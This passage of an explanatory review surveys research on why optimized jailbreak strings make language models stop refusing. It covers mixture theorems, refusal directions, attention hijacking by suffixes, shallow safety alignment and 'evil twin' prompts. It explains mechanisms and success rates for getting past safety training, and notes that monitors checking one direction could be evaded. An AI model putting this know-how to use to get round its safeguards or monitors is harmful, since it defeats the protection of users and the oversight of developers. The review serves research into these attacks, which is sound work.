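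Choosing tokens by search works far better than drawing them at random. Suppose the evidence from each token varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total for a random string of twenty tokens then has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so only about one string in three billion reaches the 13.8 needed for even odds. A search that tries eight tokens at each position and keeps the best one gains about 0.7 per position, or about 14 in total, after only 160 tests.

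Real searches are harder because each token's contribution depends on the others. The illustration also makes random strings look far weaker than the garbled requests Hu and colleagues tested. Garbling may work mainly by removing evidence for refusal.

### Does evidence add up in real models?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar equation on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of about that size. They filled prompts with up to 128 invented exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath would. They then measured the chance that the model would answer a new question in the same character. In some tests they also steered the model, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Their equation for the log odds is

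$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b + c\,N^{1-\eta} + a\,m,$$

where b is the starting value, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The other letters are fitted constants. On data left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take for the new character to become the more likely one.

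The exponent 1 − η is less than 1, so each further example adds less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix. If the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks as β/n^η, with η below 1, the total still grows without limit, but the prompt has to be longer. With η at one half, the worked case would need about 90 sentences instead of 18.

These experiments support the idea that natural examples accumulate as evidence. They provide little evidence about searched strings, which they did not include, or about refusals, because the models only answered questions about character or, in one other test, labelled the sentiment of financial sentences. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than it describes single responses.

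Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) examined which part of the equation post-training changes in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They first trained small models on text from five artificial sources, so that the training data were a mixture, and then trained them further on one source alone. A little of this extra training mostly shifted weight towards the favoured source, while more of it also damaged what the models had learned about the others. Larger models needed more of the extra training before the weights shifted.

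In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, the post-trained model was less likely to show harmful behaviour at the start, but it picked up the behaviour from examples as readily as before. In the terms of the mixture theorem, post-training had lowered α and left β unchanged. Wolf and colleagues instead estimated that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained version of Llama 2 than in the pretrained one, which would make the bad behaviour easier to bring out with a prompt. They present this as a conjecture, and their estimates rely on substitute components.

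A good fit by the Bayesian curve does not prove that a model is a mixture, because curves that assume no mixture fitted the full data about as well in the tests on artificial sources. The Bayesian curve did best when Arora and colleagues fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and used it to predict the rest.

### Counting harmful and safe answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it), rather than using a mixture of two authors. A concept is harmful if questions about it lead mostly to harmful answers in the world that the model learns to imitate. An attacker changes only the query.

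Suppose the model has n possible answers for a given concept, some harmful and some safe. Its response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called the output simplex, which is a triangle when there are three answers. The harmful zone contains every list that gives the harmful answers a total probability of at least p. The threshold p is small because an attacker can ask about 1/p times and expect one harmful answer.

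Su and colleagues assume a bounded adversary, who can move the model's list up to a distance ε towards the harmful zone by changing the query. A jailbreak exists if the model's response to the direct question is in the harmful zone or within ε of it. They treat the trained model as a random draw from all the models that training might produce, and prove that a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least

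$$1 - \gamma_s\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)\bigr), \qquad a_\varepsilon \approx \frac{h - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}.$$

Here h is the number of harmful answers and Φ is the normal distribution function. The factor 1 − Φ(a_ε) approximates the share of the simplex that the attacker cannot reach. γ_s is the highest density of trained models in that safe region, relative to an even spread over the whole simplex.

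Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible answers are harmful and the threshold p is 1%. A list of probabilities chosen at random would give the harmful answers about 10% in total, ten times the threshold. By the exact formula in the proof, only about one part in 10^64 of the simplex lies outside the harmful zone. If the attacker can also shift half a percentage point of probability to harmful answers, that share falls to about one part in 10^92.

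Developers do not choose models at random from the simplex, so these numbers are less decisive than they look. Safety training is supposed to concentrate models in the safe region, however small it is. A method that always succeeded would have a γ_s of at least 10^92, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues state this condition. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for images similarly depends on a limit on density.

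The theorem also assumes that some rewording moves the response by ε in the direction the attacker wants, which is much of what an explanation of jailbreaks has to account for. Like the mixture theorem, it does not distinguish a natural rewording from a string found by search.

### What if the weight is zero?

If α is exactly zero, ln(1/α) is infinite and no prompt can give the ill-behaved component any weight. Common training methods are unlikely to achieve this. Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Su and colleagues use the known best solution to that training problem,

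$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where r is the reward for answering prompt x with y and τ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential is never zero, so any answer that the reference model could give remains possible. If τ is 0.1 and a harmful answer's reward is 2 lower than a safe one's, training makes the harmful answer about 500 million times less likely relative to the safe one, but does not rule it out.

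One proposed remedy is to compare the model's answers to harmful prompts with what the reference model would say if the prompt also asked it to be safe. On one test set, this lowered the average success rate of direct harmful requests and ten kinds of attack from 42% to 37%.

The mixture theorem needs a component that stays ill-behaved after every prompt, so a small chance of every harmful answer is not enough. A model in which each new sentence has a one in a million chance of being bad, whatever came before it, can produce any bad text, but its α is zero. Ten bad sentences in a row have a probability of 10^−60, and each further bad sentence makes the run a million times less likely, whereas a persistently bad component of any fixed weight would make long bad runs far more common. No prompt could make this model worse. Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as covering any behaviour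 that a model has a finite probability of showing, which is broader than what they prove.

Unlike this imaginary model, real models adapt to what they read, and much of their usefulness depends on it. But a developer might train a model to adapt less to bad text. If the total evidence any prompt could supply stayed well below ln(1/α), even a very long prompt would fail.

### Existence and cost

Newer results prove, without assuming a mixture, that bad inputs exist. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that GPT-type transformers can produce any output from some input, for almost every setting of their weights. The proof relies on a common design in which each layer normalizes its input x, computes a bounded correction f(x) from the result, and adds the correction to x. The layer produces a target y when x = y − f(x). Because f is continuous and bounded,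 Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists.

Safety training cannot remove this property, because it changes only the weights. But the inputs in the proof are arbitrary lists of numbers, and a user who types text can supply only the lists that correspond to tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that such an input may be infeasible to find.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) contains a simpler argument that one successful prompt implies infinitely many, because an attacker can always add harmless padding. This argument also does not establish how hard it is to find the first successful prompt.

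The mixture theorem comes closest to measuring the effort an attack requires, because its proof describes how to build the prompt. The method requires samples from the ill-behaved component, so an attacker without access to that component has to find a substitute. The theorem gives no estimate of the effort needed to find a short string by search.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured how many tries an attack needs on medium-sized open models when it uses random variations of a request. The success rate did not follow a fixed power law as the number of tries grew. With many tries, the shape of the curve depended on the hardest requests in the test set, so an estimate from one set of requests may not hold for another.

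## What happens inside a model when an optimized string stops it refusing?

The theorems about prompts do not depend on how a language model computes its probabilities. With an open model, researchers can record every number it computes between prompt and reply, change some of them and observe the effect. Several groups have used such experiments to trace how a string of a few dozen tokens turns a refusal into an answer, mostly in models with 1 to 13 billion weights.

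### From the prompt to the first word

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, keeps a running list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. The list starts as a fixed entry for that token, and each layer then adds two corrections to it:

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

Here x is the list for token i at the start of layer l. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token's list separately. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens and is the only way one token can affect another. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to token i's list.

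Chat software wraps the user's message in a template that ends with markers closing the user's turn and opening the model's. The model computes the first word of its reply from its internal activity at the last marker. These markers are the same in every conversation, so if the activity at them differs between a harmful and a harmless request, attention must have carried that difference over from the message.

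### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for this difference by running each of their 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At every layer and every closing marker, they averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and marker. They tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best removed refusals when erased and best produced them when added, while changing other behaviour little. This is the model's refusal direction. Erasing it means subtracting each activation's component along it, at every layer and token:

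$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

In all 13 models, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. In the largest model tested from each of five families, removing the direction changed scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. The direction therefore helps cause refusal and has little to do with general ability. Arditi and colleagues caution that it may represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

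They then used the refusal direction to study a single optimized suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small Alibaba model. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless requests. In each run, they measured how closely the activity at the last token lined up with the direction.

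In this model, the alignment was high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with the random suffixes, but the optimized suffix lowered it to about the level of the harmless requests. This does not contradict the success of random garbling in Hu and colleagues' tests, because garbling alters the request itself, while a random suffix leaves it intact.

Arditi and colleagues also identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended mostly to the harmful request. When the optimized suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed less to the refusal direction. This was tested with only one suffix on one small model, so the result may not hold for others.

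### How a suffix takes attention from the request

A head's weights come from scores. If token i has score sᵢ, its weight is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request has 20 tokens scoring 2 each and a suffix has 20 tokens scoring 0 each. The request then gets 88% of the weight. If one suffix token's score rises to 7, the request's share falls to 12%. A head that gives the request little weight passes on little information from the request, so the suffix does not have to cancel that information.

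Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this explanation on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized against a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To find which later tokens a suffix acts through, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of those tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the closing template markers, while blocking it to the opening words of the reply only occasionally had an effect.

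They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of attacks. Both attacks in a pair made the same request, but only one succeeded. They copied the attention output at the closing markers from the successful run into the failed one. This alone turned most of the failures into successes, although the failed prompt kept its original suffix. The two tests are strong evidence that these suffixes affect Gemma 2 2B mainly through a few tokens that the user does not write.

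Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last marker. If y is the total attention output there and y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, the group's dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The values for all the tokens add up to 1. In one example, the request began to lose its dominance after about the seventh layer, and the optimized suffix became dominant after about the fifteenth. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

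Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at the most informative layers was 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank. The trend held even among attempts that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of success. In another test, researchers reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to a tenth of their size. This lowered the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models. The suffixes were created before this change, so the test provides little evidence about suffixes optimized against the altered model.

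*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, connects hijacking to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token, often a punctuation mark or template marker, that receives far more attention from later tokens than its content would seem to justify. The paper reports that tokens in optimized suffixes tend to become sinks. These sinks change the residual stream along the refusal direction, and the changes accumulate from layer to layer until little of the refusal signal is left. Weakening the sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%. The result held for several models and kinds of suffix attack.

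### Which suffixes work on other requests

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, that suppression should also predict which suffixes transfer to requests they weren't optimized for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They made 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human raters in 98.65% of the cases they checked.

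They examined three quantities. The first, which they call refusal connectivity, is the strength of the refusal direction v when the model reads the request alone. The second, suffix push, is how far the suffix lowers that strength:

$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}} \cdot v \;-\; a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot v$$

Here a is the activation at the end of the prompt. The third is the size of the change the suffix causes at right angles to the refusal direction.

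Attacks succeeded more often when the request had low refusal connectivity and the suffix had a large push. Push was the most important factor in every model except Vicuna. The change at right angles mattered less, and its importance varied between models.

In every model, the similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and a new request explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Statistical models that also accounted for the specific request and suffix explained 61% to 79%. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A suffix's effect therefore seems to depend little on the topic of the request.

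These results count somewhat against the version of the data-manifold account in which a strange string works mainly by pushing internal activity in directions that safety training never touched. If that version were right, the change at right angles to the refusal direction should matter most. Instead, the string mostly lowers a signal that is also low for ordinary harmless requests. However, the right-angle measure is crude because it adds up changes in thousands of directions, and a few of them could matter a great deal.

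### A default that acts on the first few words

All these measurements concern the moment before the reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this moment matters because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B's chat version began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

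"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested how much a refusal opening achieves without safety training. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, the same opening lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its replies.

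To check whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions token by token. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the same harmful answer, and at each position measured how much the probabilities for the next token differed:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

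The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the versions agree. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later for both Llama 2 and Gemma.

They trace this to how developers train models. People who write example answers almost never write one that starts to explain a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model only on replies it generates, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also reports that safety training changes early positions in a reply most and later ones very little.

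A simple calculation shows why this would leave a default exposed. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening}).$$

Suppose safety training lowers the chance of an agreeable opening to one in a million, but leaves a one-half chance that a reply with such an opening goes on to give the harmful answer. A plain request then almost never gets an answer. The usual search for an optimized string targets an agreeable opening, and if it raises the chance of one to 90%, the attacker gets an answer 45% of the time. If the model also had a 5% chance of turning back to a refusal at each of the next 50 tokens, only about 8% of harmful replies would get through those tokens without a refusal, and the attacker's success rate would fall from 45% to about 3.5%.

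Qi and colleagues measured this weakness by starting the safety-trained models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer. As they added more tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%. This would explain why Li and colleagues' compliant passages worked so much better at the start of the reply.

Many optimized suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many raised the success rate even when the attacker had already written that opening. Blocking attention from the suffix to the closing markers still stopped more than 60% of these attacks for most suffixes.

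A model with a shallow refusal default can also have internal information that a reply is harmful and still continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open the model's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the internal activity there. This activity distinguished harmful from harmless replies far better than activity at the last ordinary token did, and the distinction became clearer as the reply grew longer.

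How shallow a model's safety training is can depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

### Evidence against a single switch

The Llama 2 models evidently had a way of arriving at a safe answer that didn't depend on the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction and used no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the models gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of 159 requests. With the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, they did so for only 4% to 23%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models.

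Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate processes in a model. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and for refusal diverge in some layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a similar structure in five model families. When two directions are nearly at right angles, an input can suppress one without changing the other. This may resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention. They found that an optimized suffix greatly reduced the refusal signal, while an earlier study found that such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both could be right if the two groups measured different directions.

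In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) asked whether refusal in Llama 2 7B depends on one place in the model or is spread across it. They compared suffixes that suppressed the refusal direction at a single layer and token with suffixes that suppressed it at every layer and token. They scored the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases and by using two models trained to detect harmful content.

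| Condition | No refusal phrase | Unsafe, according to Llama Guard | Harmful, according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix that targets one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix that targets all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction erased inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

By the first measure, suppressing the direction everywhere worked better than suppressing it in one place, which suggests that refusal is spread out. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that a broader target may instead simply give the search better guidance. The other two measures weaken the evidence further, because the suffix that did better on one did worse on the other, and on both measures at least 91% of the replies were harmless with either suffix. The suffixes mostly removed the refusal phrases without producing harmful answers. Erasing the direction inside the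 model did produce harmful answers, which suggests that these suffixes reproduced only part of that effect.

The same group tested a faster search on Google's Gemma 3 models. Success fell from 58% on the model with 1 billion weights to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but did not measure this. The zero comes from one limited search budget, with responses scored by checking for refusal phrases, and Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens made the search harder. In other model families, size alone is a poor predictor of success. Arditi and colleagues report that gradient-guided suffixes succeeded on 34.5% of requests to the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, 28% at 13 billion and 36% at 70 billion.

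*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) questions whether a single direction acts as a switch between refusal and compliance. It covers 32,507 prompts on Vicuna 7B, including successful jailbreaks from seven methods. Harmful and harmless requests overlapped in most layers, with no flat boundary between them. If one direction separated refusal from compliance, there would be such a boundary, and a jailbreak would cross it. The harmful requests instead clustered inside a closed region, and the jailbreaks moved out of it into areas of their own, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The same data looked neatly separable with only about 100 prompts of each kind, as in some earlier studies.

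Researchers shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions to test whether leaving the region matters in itself. Without a shift, Vicuna refused more than 99% of the requests. The refusal rate fell steeply over a narrow range of shift sizes, and deeper layers needed larger shifts to produce the drop. Leaving the region in almost any direction weakened refusal, which would explain the success of random garbling better than a single refusal switch would. But a large random shift disturbs everything the model computes, so some of the drop may reflect general damage. Vicuna is also an old model with weak safety training.

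A closed region and a refusal direction can both exist. Pushing an activation far enough along one direction takes it out of any closed region, so Arditi and colleagues may have found just one of many directions that work. If so, a monitor that checks only that direction would miss attacks that use others.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which attempts would succeed. When the probes had seen examples of every method, they were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three of them. When the researchers trained probes on nine of the most successful methods and tested them on a tenth, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception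 was a Mistral model without safety training. The drop in accuracy suggests that jailbreaks do not all turn off the same signal in the same way.

### Natural jailbreaks and optimized strings compared

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimized strings with other text by adding six kinds of suffix to each of 30 harmful requests: random text, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful but harmless instructions, a hand-written jailbreak that demands cooperation, and optimized strings. The optimized strings were more than 1.5 times as dominant at the last template marker as any other kind, and they suppressed the request's own contribution much more. The hand-written jailbreak also hijacked attention, so the difference between optimized strings and ordinary language is large but one of degree.

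*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven jailbreak methods on five models. Probes trained to tell harmful prompts from safe ones were about 99% accurate from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B onwards. Some natural-language methods disguise the request as a routine task, such as completing code or filling in a table, or set it inside a layered story. The probes classified these prompts as safe at every layer. Other methods use software to repeatedly rewrite the request in fluent language, and the probes classified the resulting prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

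The researchers also translated the activity at each layer into the words it made most likely. For the disguised requests, these were "Sure", "Here" or terms from the task, with no sign of refusal at any layer. In their example of an optimized suffix, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words, and "Sure" became clearly more likely only in the last few layers. On this evidence, a good disguise prevents the refusal signal from arising, while the optimized suffix outweighs it after it arises. He and colleagues describe this conflict for only some of the optimized prompts. They also worked with only 400 prompts, so Gao and colleagues' warning about small samples applies.

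Natural prompts also differ from one another. For one fluent prompt written by another model, the likely first words were all refusals, just as they were for a plain harmful request. By this measure, the optimized string was more like the disguised requests than the fluent prompt was.

The methods work differently but share some effects. He and colleagues found that all seven strengthened the parts of the model that promote agreement and weakened those that promote refusal. In Gao and colleagues' data, both fluent rewrites and meaningless suffixes moved prompts out of the region where harmful requests cluster. Optimized strings differ mainly in producing these effects by taking over the model's attention, to an extent that Ben-Tov and colleagues did not see even in the most dominant suffixes on harmless requests.

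## Is an optimized string noise to the model, or does it carry meaning?

An optimized string can draw a model's attention away from a harmful request and weaken its refusal signal, and there are two rival explanations for why the model responds to the string at all. The first builds on the data-manifold account and treats the string as noise that takes the model outside the conditions in which training shaped its behaviour. In the second, the string expresses something that the model learned from its data but that people cannot read. Researchers often call the first kind of input a "bug" and the second a "feature", after a 2019 paper on image classifiers.

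### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number that one can compute from an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f with an average of zero is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this stays true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to the image:

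$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of an image's 3,072 values is on average 0.01 above normal in cats and 0.01 below normal in dogs, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody could see this pattern, but the sum of the values would be about 31 above normal for cats and 31 below for dogs, with a standard deviation of 11, so it would identify the animal 99.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers every value by 8/255, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, lowers the sum by 96. A typical cat image's sum falls from 31 to −65, so the image shows the dog pattern about twice as strongly as a typical dog image does.

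To test whether real adversarial examples work this way, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it a chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting data set looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this data set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

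| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class that depends on the true class, and labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the visible content is misleading. If the rule turns dogs into frogs, every picture of a dog is labeled "frog", so a classifier that learned from visible shapes would get ordinary dogs wrong. The 43.7% accuracy therefore suggests that the new classifier relied heavily on the perturbations. It also suggests that the perturbations contain patterns found in real photographs, because arbitrary quirks of the first classifier would have taught the new one nothing about such photographs.

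This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the third kind of data set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses published in the online journal Distill in August 2019, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations contained faint traces of visible features. A simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-class data, so leakage explains part of that result. After training on the data with the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the third row of the table is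 the stronger evidence.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar result without any perturbations. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and trained a new classifier on those images, using the first classifier's wrong answers as labels. The new classifier was right on 49.7% of the test images. Wallace attributes both results to distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this is compatible with their view. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a second classifier could learn the same association, which helps somewhat on real pictures. They argue that the second classifier can learn something useful from the first one's errors only if those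 errors reflect something useful.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also carry almost no information about real images. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. In a repeat of the relabelling experiment, a model trained on these examples reached 2.5% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% for a model trained on examples from the standard attack.

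Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden pattern to exploit. The images were all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran then trained a network until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from overfitting.

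Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that are features from those that are not, which it calls "adversarial bugs". So the image research does not establish which kind a given adversarial example is, since that depends on the search that produced it.

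In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how meaningful these features are. They made images that contained only robust or only non-robust features and used them with four training methods, three of which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave under every method, while non-robust features gave only 31% under the least favourable one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Language models also learn mostly without labels, by predicting text, so this may weaken the analogy with images, although text prediction could have shortcuts of its own.

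### Unreadable prompts that do the work of readable ones

For text, the features account implies that an unreadable prompt can have the same effect on a model as a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for such pairs in *Prompts have evil twins*. They sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt p* and looked for another prompt p that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured the difference between the prompts by averaging ln P(r | p*) − ln P(r | p) over replies r to the original prompt, the same kind of measure Qi and colleagues used to compare two versions of a model.

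The garbled "evil twin" of a request to describe how stars form scored 4.4, which means a reply to the original prompt was typically about 80 times less probable after the twin. GPT-4 was given the same replies to work out what prompt had produced them. Its guess, a sensible question about the creation of stars, scored 16.3, which means a reply was typically about 12 million times less probable after it. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it ended closer to the original prompt than that guess in 92 of 100 cases.

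The twins also worked on other models. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues optimized 100 of them on Vicuna 7B and had GPT-4 grade the replies. GPT-4 gave the top grade to 71 replies from Vicuna itself, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Some of this transfer may come from readable words, because the searches began from readable guesses and many twins still contain words that reveal the topic, such as "eternity" in the twin of a question about eternity. But the strange tokens also affect the output, since replacing one token usually changed the output more in a twin than in its original.

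Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that models could translate back into a given sentence. Each search started from a version of the sentence with its words shuffled and special characters inserted, so this shuffled version is a useful control. They then asked models questions about the content. The table shows average results for five models that were not used in the search.

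| Version of the text | Facts about invented things | Simple word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with inserted characters | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The search roughly halved the loss that shuffling had caused, and the improvement carried over to models the search had never used. Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on unnatural versions of 1,000 instructions, leaving the answers in ordinary English. A judge compared these models with models trained on the natural instructions. The models trained on the unnatural versions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, an average of 49.71%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

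That result is weaker evidence about the strings than it seems, because models can learn a good deal from the answers alone. On a separate set of tests, the smallest model scored 0.557 after training on natural instructions, 0.547 on unnatural ones and 0.516 with the instructions left blank. The largest model scored 0.760, 0.748 and 0.631, which is better evidence that the strings carry meaning. The strings also kept many words from the original sentences, and when Duan and colleagues excluded those words, performance fell considerably. They conclude that models pick out the relevant words, ignore the rest and infer the correct order.

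Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a similar view by testing the individual tokens in such prompts. They made 208 ten-token prompts that each led an open model to write a particular sentence. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the output. They then tried 10,000 substitutes for each remaining token. Some tokens were filler that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others had few working substitutes, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token could rarely be replaced without changing the output, and it usually led naturally into the output's first word. People who had seen the output could also identify the important tokens fairly well.

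### Suffixes that carry a style

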